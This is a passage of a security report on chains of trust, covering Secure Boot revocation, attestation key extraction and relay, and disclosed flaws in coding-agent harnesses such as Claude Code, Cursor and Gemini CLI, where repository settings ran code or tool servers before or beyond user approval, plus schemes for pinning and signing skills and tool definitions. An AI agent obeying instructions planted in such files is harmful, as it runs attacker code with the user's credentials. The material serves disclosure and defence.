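Several of these remedies depend on the forbidden list, which has limited space. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that many Linux systems use. A malformed configuration file could make GRUB run arbitrary code at startup. Several generations of GRUB had the flaw, and each distributor had built its own copies, so blocking the vulnerable copies added three certificates and 150 digests to the forbidden list.

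The BootHole entries took up about 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs typically have for revocation, according to figures from Red Hat's bootloader team quoted by ESET. Together with earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, which left room for only one more response of that size. Some older devices did not have enough room even for the BootHole entries, according to the NSA. BlackLotus was worse because the digests of the vulnerable Windows bootloaders exceeded the available memory on many devices.

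Developers responded by revoking versions instead of individual files. Each program carries a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a security flaw, and the machine stores the lowest number it will accept. If the minimum for GRUB is 4, the shim won't load any copy from generations 1 to 3, however many there are. Shims have supported this since version 15.3, and Microsoft introduced a similar scheme for the Windows bootloader in 2024.

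However, the shim enforces the minimum version, and the firmware does not. Shims older than version 15.3 don't check for a minimum, so an attacker can avoid the version check by substituting one of them. This is why Microsoft had to revoke the eleven shims by digest. The newer method saves space only once the programs that ignore it are on the forbidden list.

Revoking a program can also stop machines that still depend on it from starting. CERT/CC therefore advises administrators to update trusted programs and certificates before applying revocations, and to test the result before deploying it widely. Waiting to revoke the old files leaves them usable for longer.

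Revoking an unsafe program protects a machine only once the machine receives the updated revocation list. *From Trust to Trouble* (Binarly, 2025) found that in January 2025 Microsoft's published list had 643 entries, while the UEFI Forum's, which device makers followed, had 596. The two had diverged in July 2024, when Microsoft added newly discovered programs and the Forum did not. The service that distributes the list to most Linux machines also had the older version. For about six months, machines that relied on the Forum or this service still accepted programs that Microsoft had publicly identified as unsafe.

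Some of the entries themselves were wrong. In 2022, the Forum listed two vulnerable drivers by hashes of the whole files, but firmware uses a digest that leaves out certain parts, such as the signature. The entries could never match, so both drivers remained usable for more than a year. Binarly also counted 61 inconsistencies among some of the oldest entries but judged them harmless. The lists agreed again by 21 January 2025.

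Binarly then examined more than 5,000 recent firmware images and found an outdated forbidden list in almost 60 percent of them. Many machines therefore depend on a later operating system update to correct the list, so the figure doesn't show what share of PCs in use were exposed.

In December 2025, NSA advised owners to confirm that Secure Boot is on and enforcing, and that its keys and lists come from the expected companies, instead of assuming that their machines are protected. Warning signs include test certificates and misplaced entries, such as forbidden digests on the allowed list. NSA also warned administrators not to infer that Secure Boot is active just because a machine has a TPM, encrypts its disk or uses attestation. A verifier may never check the Secure Boot settings that a TPM records.

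Restoring the factory keys repairs most faulty configurations. But on a PKfail machine the factory key may be the test key, and then the owner needs new firmware. The equivalent problem for agent content is how to notify every harness that a skill is no longer approved, and whether each harness would check before loading the skill again.

### Attestation keys taken from hardware

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a person with physical access to a server could extract attestation signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. That person could then use a key to sign reports for software that had no hardware protection.

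The attack used a device placed between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. It also required control of the operating system, which an operator already has. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

The underlying weakness came from a trade-off between stronger encryption and protecting more memory. Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same location always produces the same encrypted bytes, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Intel's earlier desktop processors used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 MB, while the server processors protect up to a terabyte.

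The researchers passed attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running a language model interface with no protection. AMD's newest server processors were also vulnerable to this kind of observation, and on them the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is a breach of confidentiality, but it is not the same as extracting AMD's attestation key.

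Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that it does not undertake to prevent such physical attacks, and it advised relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. It also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD took the same position on physical attacks and said it planned no mitigations.

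Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. The chipmakers had stated in documents published years earlier that their protections did not cover this kind of tampering, so they did not break a promise. But many services adopted enclaves so that customers would not have to trust the operator, and the exclusion removes much of that benefit. Chuang and colleagues point out the same gap. It matters less in a guarded data centre than in a network that anyone can join with a server at home.

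Some services have since begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. A customer who receives an attestation of what an agent loaded at startup would have to ask who could physically reach the machine that signed it.

### Relay

An attacker may not need to extract a key if an uncompromised machine will sign on another's behalf. Suppose a company promises to process medical records on a server in a guarded data centre, but rents one uncompromised server there and sends the records to a machine in its own workshop. When a customer sends a nonce, the company forwards it to the rented server, which returns a valid signature over approved measurements. The nonce is fresh and the signature is genuine, but the measurements describe the rented server rather than the machine that has the records.

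Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that this attack is possible because attestation identifies what is running but not where. They also consider a subtler version, in which the attacker runs the protected virtual machine locally and forwards only its TPM requests to a machine in the cloud. The verifier then receives two genuine pieces of evidence, each from a different computer.

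Their defence ties the two together. In its stronger form, for a customer who rents a whole physical server, it works as follows:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the physical TPM in each server, which connects that TPM to the provider's data centre.
2. The server measures its own software as it starts. The virtual TPM's signing key works only if these measurements match the approved ones.
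3. The protected virtual machine puts the digest of that key into its own report, which the processor signs.
4. The verifier checks that the key in the report is the one that signed the TPM evidence, that both contain its nonce, and that their measurements agree.

Two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements alone would not be enough. The provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the digest of the key connects the virtual machine to it. If the attacker forwards requests to a server with a different key, the digest in the report no longer matches.

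Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel servers at Google Cloud and found the added delay low enough for practical use. The method needs registers that a virtual machine can extend after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP does not currently provide. When the cloud provider also runs the virtual TPM, as most do, the guarantee is weaker and depends more on the provider's conduct.

In either case, customers have to trust the provider not to tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues think this is reasonable, since a provider would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain. They also give a formal proof, but it assumes that the attacker controls only software and cannot forge hardware signatures. It does not cover an attacker who has extracted an attestation key, as in TEE.fail.

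Intel has proposed a simpler statement, in which the operator signs a list of the processors it controls. This shows who has custody of a machine but not whether its host software is intact, so Rezabek and colleagues see it as a complement to their method. An engineer at Ritual, a company that uses protected hardware, compared the large cloud providers in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Microsoft's cloud supplied a certificate showing that a protected virtual machine was running there, while Google's supplied none for its ordinary protected virtual machines. The engineer could run Google's published firmware on a privately owned machine and get a report that looked the same as one from Google's cloud. Intel's scheme would let users tell the two apart, but the tools for it were not yet available.

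Similarly, a customer of an agent service has to ask whether the agent answering their requests is running on the machine that produced the evidence.

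## What has happened when agents acted on files before checking them?

The published failures of coding agents are simpler than those of Secure Boot. In the cases below, the check was a question to a person, so none involves a forged signature or a leaked signing key. When a developer first starts a coding agent in a folder, the harness shows a trust prompt asking whether they trust the folder. The project's settings, startup commands and tools should take effect only after the developer says yes. Researchers found that some harnesses acted before the developer answered (an ordering error) and some applied the answer to something the developer had not approved (a binding error).

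### Three flaws in Claude Code

On 25 February 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed three flaws in Claude Code, all of which Anthropic had already fixed. Each flaw depended on settings stored in the project's repository (Donenfeld and Vanunu, *Caught in the Hook*, 2026).

For the first flaw, the researchers added a startup command to a project's settings that opened the calculator. According to the trust prompt at the time, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and the agent asked before running ordinary commands during a session, so the researchers expected a second question. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the folder. Nothing ran before the user answered the trust prompt, but the harness then did more than the user had agreed to.

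Anthropic fixed an arbitrary code execution vulnerability in Claude Code by rewording the startup warning. According to Anthropic's explanation in GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), the old warning had not made clear that answering yes would let Claude Code run files without further confirmation.

The second flaw let a project start tool servers without the user's approval. A project can list servers for the harness to start, and the reworded prompt warned about them. But the project's settings could also approve those servers in advance, a feature meant to save teammates from setting up each tool by hand. When the researchers used this feature, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before anyone could read it. Anthropic changed the harness so that no server starts before the user approves,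 whatever the project's settings contain.

The third flaw could expose a user's API key, a credential that gives access to the account, without requiring any program from the project. A project's settings could change the internet address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests containing the key while the prompt was still open, so an attacker could collect it even if the user then refused the folder. Keys in the same workspace share its files, so one stolen key could expose a whole team's uploads. Anthropic's fix holds back all requests until the user accepts.

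| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup commands ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025, as a GitHub advisory |
| Tool servers started before the answer | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025, as CVE-2025-59536 |
| Requests carrying a key left before the answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026, as CVE-2026-21852 |

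The second and third flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Their entries, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), recorded no known exploitation when they were published.

### Finding everything that runs first

Finding every action an agent takes before the prompt is harder than moving one of them after it. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code used git, the version control program, to check the state of a repository before showing the prompt. Git follows a configuration file inside the repository, and that file can name a program for git to run, so a check that seems only to read the repository can also run a program.

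Anthropic stopped running that git command before the prompt, but Nizry then found five others that still ran before it. One of them read the project's history. The repository's configuration could make git verify the signatures on past changes and could also choose the program that verified them, so an attacker could make git run their own program instead of the signature checker. Anthropic had fixed this by 16 December 2025, along with two kinds of project setting that also ran code too early. Nizry notes that Microsoft's VS Code and the JetBrains editors previously had a very similar flaw.

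Even a version check caused a problem in November 2025. When Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a tool that installs software packages, Yarn could run code from the project, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025).

In a measured boot, the firmware hashes the next program as plain bytes before running it. A harness that calls a helper program in an unchecked folder lacks this protection, because the helper may read its own instructions from that folder. The harness is safer if it runs no other program in the folder and opens no connection until the user has decided whether to trust the folder.

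Anthropic was still making fixes like this in late 2026. On 30 October, it changed one of Claude Code's review commands to check whether the user trusts the folder before running git. A week later, it changed Claude Code so that when a user adds an extra folder to a session, that folder's plugin catalogues load only after the user accepts its trust prompt.

### Project files that configured the check

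A flaw published in March 2026 let a project suppress Claude Code's trust prompt. Claude Code has several permission modes, one of which skips most requests for approval. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), the harness read the project's own settings and chose a mode before deciding whether to show the prompt. If those settings selected the permissive mode, the prompt never appeared. Secure boot would have an equivalent flaw if the firmware read its list of accepted keys from the disk it was about to check. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

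An attacker could also get a malicious repository treated as a project the user already trusted. Git allows one project to have several working folders, each with a small file that points to shared data. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) records that Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user trusted a project, without validating its contents. An attacker who knew or guessed the location of a folder the user had trusted could point the file there, and the malicious repository's startup commands would then run immediately. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.84.

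In both cases, the file being checked influenced the check. The remedy is to take the settings that govern a check only from places the project cannot write to, but those places can be hard to identify. Claude Code's private settings file for a project normally comes from the user, but a repository could include a file with the same name. Anthropic's harness now uses git to check whether the file belongs to the repository before accepting any tool approvals in it. Because running git is risky, the harness does this only in a trusted folder. In almost any other folder, those approvals wait until the user has answered the trust prompt. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code applied approvals from such a file even in folders the user had never trusted, provided git was not tracking the file.

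### Approval attached to a name

Cursor is a code editor built around language models. Like Claude Code, it can start tool servers that a project defines, and the user had to approve each one the first time. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor then recorded only the server's name.

Suppose a developer approves a project's server called "formatter", which runs a harmless program. A contributor later keeps the name but substitutes a different program. Cursor would find "formatter" among the approved names and start the new program without asking, every time the developer opened the project. To exploit this, an attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to the developer's machine.

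Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, brought the prompt back. The user must then approve the changed entry before it can take effect.

This repair works because the approval now applies only to the exact text the user accepted, so any later edit needs a new approval. The effect is similar to pinning a digest of the entry. Cursor asks again even when only a space has changed. To ignore harmless edits, it would have to judge which edits are harmless, and an attacker could exploit any mistake.

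In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt reported the same behaviour in Claude Code 2.1.34 and 2.1.63. Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Belt, the company's position was that a user who trusts a project also trusts the continuing integrity of its files, and that anyone who can change those files already has considerable trust within the project.

This argument has some merit, since a contributor who can alter a tool's definition can often alter code that the developer will run anyway. But a tool server starts without the developer choosing to run anything, and Belt and the Check Point researchers observe that reviewers tend to pay less attention to configuration files than to code. The argument also holds only if the people who can change the project next month are as trustworthy as those who could change it when the user said yes.

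Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is stricter about startup commands. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex hashes the exact definition of each command and skips the command until the user has reviewed that definition. Administrators' own commands are exempt. The hash does not cover scripts that the definition refers to. Tool servers did not get this separate review. In Datadog's tests, Codex started a project's server as soon as the user trusted the folder.

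### TrustFall and the meaning of a yes

On 7 May 2026, the AI security company Adversa published a study of what happens after the user accepts. Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, tested the command-line versions of four coding agents and found that in all of them, a project could have its own tool servers start as soon as the user trusted the folder. A server runs with the user's full privileges, so it can read passwords and other projects on the same machine. It starts before the model has done anything. The prompts differed in how much they told the user:

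| Agent | Does the prompt mention tool servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's tool servers could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. The later prompt asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It does not say that programs will start at once or that they can reach files outside the folder. Claude Code has a separate prompt for a project's tool servers, but in the version Utevsky examined, the project's own settings could supply the answer in advance.

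Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. It regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and accepting the prompt as consent to all of it. On this view, code that runs after the user accepts is expected behavior, but CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because code ran before the user answered.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt does not describe. The report also points to an inconsistency. If a project's settings request the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with refusal preselected. It shows no such warning when a project approves its own tool servers, although they can do at least as much damage. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product,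 and that the second warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

Adversa did not report the problem separately to the other vendors. Utevsky's reason was that one cannot disclose a convention shared by several vendors the way one discloses a vulnerability to a single vendor. The account therefore contains no reply from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Anthropic is consistent about requiring approval before code runs, and TrustFall does not break that order. It is closer to the first Check Point flaw, which Anthropic did treat as a vulnerability and fixed by making the prompt clearer. If accepting the prompt counts as consent to the whole configuration, the prompt's wording is part of the security mechanism, and removing a warning weakens it. Utevsky recommends a separate prompt for tool servers, with refusal as the default, and wants harnesses to ignore any approval included in the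 project itself.

### A person as the root of trust

In these designs, the user's answer serves as the root of trust for the project's files. Secure boot firmware gets the same result whenever it compares the same bytes with the same keys, but a developer answers from a general impression, often before reading any of the files. Utevsky likens Claude Code's prompt to the one in VS Code, and observes, without measuring it, that developers click through the VS Code prompt dozens of times a week. Attackers already depend on such habits. Datadog Security Labs cite a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, after which VS Code ran the attackers' code.

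Reading more carefully helps only to a degree, because many kinds of project file can influence what runs. Datadog Security Labs points out that a reviewer has to find every possible hiding place, since an attacker needs only one. In one of its tests, a project changed where Claude Code looked for git, so after the user accepted the folder, Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead of git.

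People are better at judging where a project came from. A developer usually knows whether a repository belongs to their employer or to a stranger who sent them a link. This judgement is like choosing which publisher's key to accept, and it can be a reasonable root of trust for provenance, though not for integrity.

Claude Code also skips the prompt in automated pipelines, where nobody is there to answer it. These pipelines often handle changes that outsiders propose. Utevsky found that Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub also enabled a project's tool servers automatically. An outsider's proposed change could therefore start a program with access to the pipeline's credentials without anyone's approval.

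Google's Gemini CLI had a similar weakness, which Google fixed in April 2026. Earlier versions automatically trusted the project folder when they ran unattended. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives the problem the maximum severity score of 10. The new version loads the project's configuration only after someone explicitly trusts the folder. Google warned that this would break some pipelines. An operator can restore the old behaviour by declaring the folder trusted in the pipeline's settings, but Gemini CLI then trusts whatever the folder contains on each run.

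Organisations can take the decision away from individual developers. In Claude Code, an administrator can use managed settings to stop projects from approving their own tool servers. But Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that the company had rarely seen customers do this (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*).

Anthropic has also reduced how often users must answer questions during a session. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing, which confines the agent's work to set limits. By November 2026, interactive sessions started by default in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Neither measure would have stopped the attack in TrustFall, because the tool servers ran outside the sandbox and started before the agent took any action to review. Datadog Security Labs advise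 developers to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, so that approving a project by mistake exposes little of value.

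## What can pinning and signing establish about instructions, skills and tools?

Cursor's repair worked because it tied each approval to exact text. A harness could likewise pin everything an agent loads. Developers have long pinned the code packages they reuse, and some publishers sign their packages so that users can tell where they came from. Both methods are now spreading to skills and tools, though the available versions differ in what they cover and who does the checking.

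### What a lockfile detects

A lockfile lists the exact packages that a project uses. In established package managers, each entry includes a digest of the package's contents, so a later installation either gets the same bytes or fails. Nesbitt (2026), who writes about package managers, reports that skill lockfiles typically record a skill's name and version but no digest, even when the registry has already computed one. A version often means whatever the publisher's repository holds at the time of download, so the publisher can change "version 1" for all later users with a single edit. Some registries also free a deleted name after a fixed period, and whoever registers it next can send different files to users whose lockfiles still list it.

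GitHub (2026) offers a skill installer that goes further by recording a digest of the skill's source folder and letting the user pin the skill to one exact revision. Publishers can also make a release immutable, so that even administrators cannot alter it. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the installer keeps the digest in the skill's main file and looks for updates by comparing it with the publisher's repository. This comparison reveals a change by the publisher but not an edit to the user's copy, and anyone who can edit that copy can also edit the stored digest.

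*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test of full-content pinning on the main machine that runs agents at Workloft. A script hashes every file in 60 installed items, including skills, plugins and a local tool server with its packages, and combines the results into one digest per item. Once a day it repeats the calculation, which takes about six seconds, and reports which files differ. The script handled all ten test cases correctly. Seven were planted changes, such as one extra line in a skill's instructions, or an edit that kept the file's size and faked its date. The other three were a deleted skill, a harmless new one and no change.

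The same people designed both the script and the cases, and any correct digest comparison would catch changes of this kind. The script also only sends alerts. If somebody altered a skill just after the 4 a.m. scan, agents could load it for almost a day before anyone was alerted. Because Alfred and Bob pinned whatever the machine already had, a skill that was malicious that evening would have entered the lockfile as approved.

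A digest also covers only the bytes somebody hashed. Nesbitt points out that one skill can use several package managers during installation, and that some skills fetch text from the web while they run. Hashing the skill's folder fixes the package names and web addresses written in it, but not the content the agent will download.

### What signatures add

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a matching digest cannot show whether the recorded bytes were ever the right ones. A publisher's signature helps answer that question, but if a single key stays online to sign every release, an intruder who gains access to it can sign anything the publisher can. People often mention three open projects together, but each deals with a different part of the problem.

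Sigstore removes the need to guard a signing key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. It also enters the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures under their accounts that they did not make.

The Update Framework (TUF) protects the step from a registry to the user's machine by dividing signing among four roles:

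- The root role states which keys are valid for the other roles. Its own keys stay offline.
- The targets role lists the approved files and their digests.
- The snapshot role states which version of these lists is current.
- The timestamp role signs short-lived statements that the snapshot is fresh. Only this key has to be online.

An intruder who takes over the registry's server can get the timestamp key but can't use it to approve a malicious file. The intruder also can't return users to an old release, because snapshot numbers only go up. If an attacker without the timestamp key keeps presenting old lists to hide a new release, the user's software detects this when the last timestamp expires.

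The third project, in-toto, covers the steps before a file reaches the registry. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, who may perform it, and which files may pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of the files that went in and came out, and a verifier checks that the digests match from one step to the next. Nesbitt applies this to xz, a compression tool whose release archive contained a backdoor that was never in the public source code. A maintainer had added it while making the archive by hand. If an in-toto plan had required the archive to match the source, verification would have failed.

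Suppose a company publishes a skill for checking invoices. With Sigstore, a user can confirm that the company's release account signed the folder. With TUF, the user can confirm that the folder is the version the company currently offers, and with in-toto, that it came from reviewed source through the steps the company specified. The skill would pass all three checks even if it contained an instruction to approve every invoice.

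Skill publishers have adopted little of this. Nesbitt finds that the equivalents for skills are mostly absent, and that some registries offer them for plugins but not for skills. Many skills come straight from a code repository with no build step, so in-toto has less to check, and the main gap for these skills is that nobody has signed the files.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception. It publishes skills that teach agents to use its software, and it signs them in what it calls a public experiment. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature is a separate file at the top level of the skill's folder. The signature uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which extends Sigstore's way of packaging signatures from single files to whole folders, so it covers scripts and reference documents as well as the main instructions. In a strict check, verification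 fails if anyone has altered or added a file.

The signature is the last stage of a longer review, and NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* separates the work of each stage:

- A scanner called SkillSpector looks for risky content, such as hidden instructions, scripts that read credentials, or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its files.
- In a live evaluation, agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill, and the difference in their scores is the skill's contribution. A skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse.
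- A skill card states the owner, licence, purpose, dependencies and known risks in a form that both people and programs can read.
- The signature lets users confirm that the published folder is the one NVIDIA signed.

NVIDIA states that signing does not prove a skill is safe. The security scan omits some supporting files, such as those for evaluation, but the signature covers the whole folder, so a valid signature is not evidence that the scanner examined every file. The skill card is the publisher's own account, and NVIDIA provides a generator that can fill in all its required fields for a person to verify. Signing the card guards against later edits but does not verify its statements.

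Two details of the verification procedure could weaken it. The example check in NVIDIA's announcement ignores unsigned files, so somebody could add a script to the folder and the check would still pass. The documentation recommends the strict check for production use. It also directs users to download NVIDIA's root certificate from the same repository that holds the skills. An intruder who controlled the repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together, and only users with a copy of the original certificate from an earlier download or another source would notice.

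### Checking at installation or at every load

NVIDIA asks users or their automated pipelines to verify a skill when they install it, and again after any local change. Its instructions do not rely on the harness to repeat the check at startup. A skill could therefore change after passing and load without a second check, unless the user had arranged one.

At least one harness, Harn, checks signatures itself. According to *skill loader.rs* in its published source code on docs.rs, the loader verifies each skill's signature when it lists the available skills, but reads the full instructions only when the agent uses the skill. This saves context space, but the loader also has to make sure that the text it reads later is the text it verified.

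A signed file may have different effects in different harnesses, even if they all accept the signature. Nesbitt notes that some harnesses enforce a skill's list of permitted tools, some treat it as advice, and others don't read it. If a reviewer signs a skill because its list only permits reading files, the user's harness may not enforce that limit.

### Metere's seven loading steps

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes putting the check inside the harness. Each skill comes with a manifest, a short structured file that names the signer and gives a version number, a sensitivity label, a verification level and a list of capabilities, such as deleting files or contacting a particular website. The harness holds a list of accepted signers and locks it before reading any skill, model output or network traffic. Nothing loaded afterwards can add a signer, which avoids the kind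 of flaw in which a project's own settings configured the check.

For each skill, the harness then goes through seven steps and stops if any of them fails:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects unknown or missing fields.
2. It looks for the signer on the locked list.
3. It verifies the signature over both the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. It checks that the signer may sign skills with this sensitivity label.
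5. It checks that the user may load skills with this label.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
7. It registers the skill's capabilities with the gate that will later allow or refuse the agent's actions.

Suppose a support engineer is allowed to sign skills labelled "internal" but not "confidential". If a thief uses the engineer's key to sign a confidential skill, the signature passes at step 3 but the skill fails at step 4. This restriction reduces the damage from one stolen key, though the thief can still sign a malicious internal skill. In ordinary code signing, by contrast, a key often covers everything its holder publishes.

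Version numbers address rollback because the harness rejects a manifest older than one it has already received for the same skill. But a newly installed harness has no earlier manifest to compare, so an attacker could still give it an old, validly signed version. TUF covers that case with fresh timestamps, which let a new user check which version is current.

The verification level determines how much a person has to supervise the skill. A skill is "unverified" by default, and a signature alone cannot raise its level. While an unverified skill is active, a person must approve every action the harness cannot undo, such as sending an email. At "declared", a signer has examined the skill and vouches that it does only what its manifest lists, so the harness approves the listed actions automatically. A "tested" skill has also passed trials with agents whose prompts push them towards destructive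 actions. The "formal" level, which Metere describes as an aspiration, would require a machine-checkable proof.

After startup, the set of loaded skills stays fixed for the session. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the harness treats the attempt as an irreversible action that needs approval, and any edited version must be verified again before the next session. Adding a skill requires a restart. Claude Code picks up changed skills while it runs, which is more convenient for users but means that the set of loaded skills can change during a session.

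Metere ran two experiments on the approval gate and its log. In the first, a program compared the files that simulated agents had changed with the log of approved actions. Over 27,000 runs, it found every deliberate fault, such as an unapproved change or a false log entry, and raised no false alarms. The comparison covers which file changed and how, but not what the agent wrote in it.

In the second experiment, ten families of language models produced 9,724 harmful and harmless requests. The open-source version of Metere's software blocked 76.3 percent of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Metere attributes the misses to attempts where the model failed to produce a real attack. The seven steps come from a working program, but neither experiment gave the loader a skill that was altered, outdated or signed by an unknown party, so the results don't show how well the steps resist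 an attacker. Metere also assumes that nobody has compromised the operator's signing key or the harness.

### Tool definitions

A user can hash a skill, which is a folder, but tool definitions arrive as messages from a server, which can send different ones next time. MCP's current rules do little about this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, gives a tool's definition a name, a description, an input format and optional extras such as an output format and annotations, but no field for a digest, a signature or a version. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) plans the next release for 30 March 2027.

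A server may change its tools. If it supports change notices, it should send one to subscribed clients (the harness's side of the connection), but the rules for tools do not require a client to ask the user again. They do require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that trust in a server rests on its web address or its location on the user's machine.

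Some of the specification's rules would still help anyone who wanted to pin definitions. A server's list may depend on the user's permissions but must not otherwise vary between connections, so a client that sees a changed definition under the same permissions can treat it as a real change. The specification also warns that server names may not be unique, so a pin should not rely on the name alone.

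Researchers have made several proposals to fill the gap:

| Proposal | What it covers | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ETDI | One tool's definition, version and permissions | The client asks the user to approve again |
| MCPS | One tool's name, description and input format, and its author's web address | The client alerts the user, rejects the tool or accepts it, depending on policy |
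| Tool-bound credentials | The agent's complete set of tools | The agent's credentials stop working until someone authorises the new set |

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool definition and issue a new version for every change. The client verifies the signature, then compares the version and a digest of the contents with those the user approved. If a provider changes the contents but keeps the old version number, the digests differ and the client asks the user for approval again. When a server offers an older version, local policy determines whether the client accepts it, so a permissive policy would allow rollback.

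Their main example also shows that a signed definition doesn't cover the program running on the server. A wallpaper tool behaves well until the user approves it. Its provider then changes the program so that it searches the user's documents, while everything the client can see stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a digest of the formal description of the server's interface, which would expose changes to it. A dishonest provider could still change the program without changing the interface, and the signed definition would remain valid.

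*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The client stores a digest for each tool under the server's address and the tool's name. It accepts the first digest it sees, so it approves a tool that is malicious from the start. Only the top two of the scheme's five trust levels require signed tool definitions, and at those levels the client rejects any change by default.

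Two programs can write the same definition as different bytes, for example by writing a number as 1 or 1.0, so Sharif puts each definition into a standard form before hashing it. The digest includes the description because attackers usually hide instructions there. It does not include annotations, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as hints, for instance that a tool only reads data. A server could therefore change a hint without changing the digest, and this would change the behavior of a client that uses the hint to skip approvals.

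The draft dates from March 2026, and its six-month term ended in September. It also relies on MCP's opening handshake to negotiate security, but the July release removed that handshake, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The draft would need revision to work with the current protocol.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) attaches the check to the agent's credentials instead. The agent's certificate contains a single digest of its entire tool set. Before the agent can use a protected resource, a verifier recomputes the digest from the agent's current tools. If an agent permitted to write and test code has since gained a web browser, the digests differ and the verifier refuses access. ETDI and MCPS examine each tool separately, so neither would reject a validly signed browser that the user had approved.

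For open-source tools, Zhou's digest includes the source code. For closed tools, it covers only the public description, which leaves the wallpaper problem unsolved. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds, and Zhou measured less than 0.02 percent added time in systems of 5 to 20 agents, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Getting an accurate list of tools is harder, because if a compromised harness reports the old list while using a new one, the digest will still match.

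### The cost of approving updates

All these methods treat a security fix and a malicious edit alike, because both change the digest. If each of Workloft's 60 items changed once a month, a rule requiring approval for every change would mean someone had to read and decide on about two changes a day. Metere expects overloaded operators to approve everything, and the evidence on trust prompts lends that some support.

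Harnesses could ask the user to approve an update only when it requests new powers. This would improve on current practice, since Nesbitt finds that skill updates usually install without asking the user again, even when they request access to another password or key. But a rewritten sentence can make a skill harmful without changing its list of powers, so this approach is better suited to updates from a publisher whose signature the user already trusts than to updates from an unknown source.

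Another option is to delay updates. Some package managers now hold back new versions for 24 to 72 hours, and Workloft refuses to approve a changed item for 14 days unless someone overrides the rule with a written reason. The delay gives other users time to discover a malicious release, if some of them install it sooner, but it also leaves known flaws in place for longer. Pinning can leave them in place indefinitely, since GitHub's tool skips pinned skills when it updates the rest.

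It makes sense for an organisation with many agents to have a few reviewers read each update once and sign it for everyone. This reduces the number of decisions and leaves them to people who have time to read, but it also makes the reviewers' keys more valuable to steal.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

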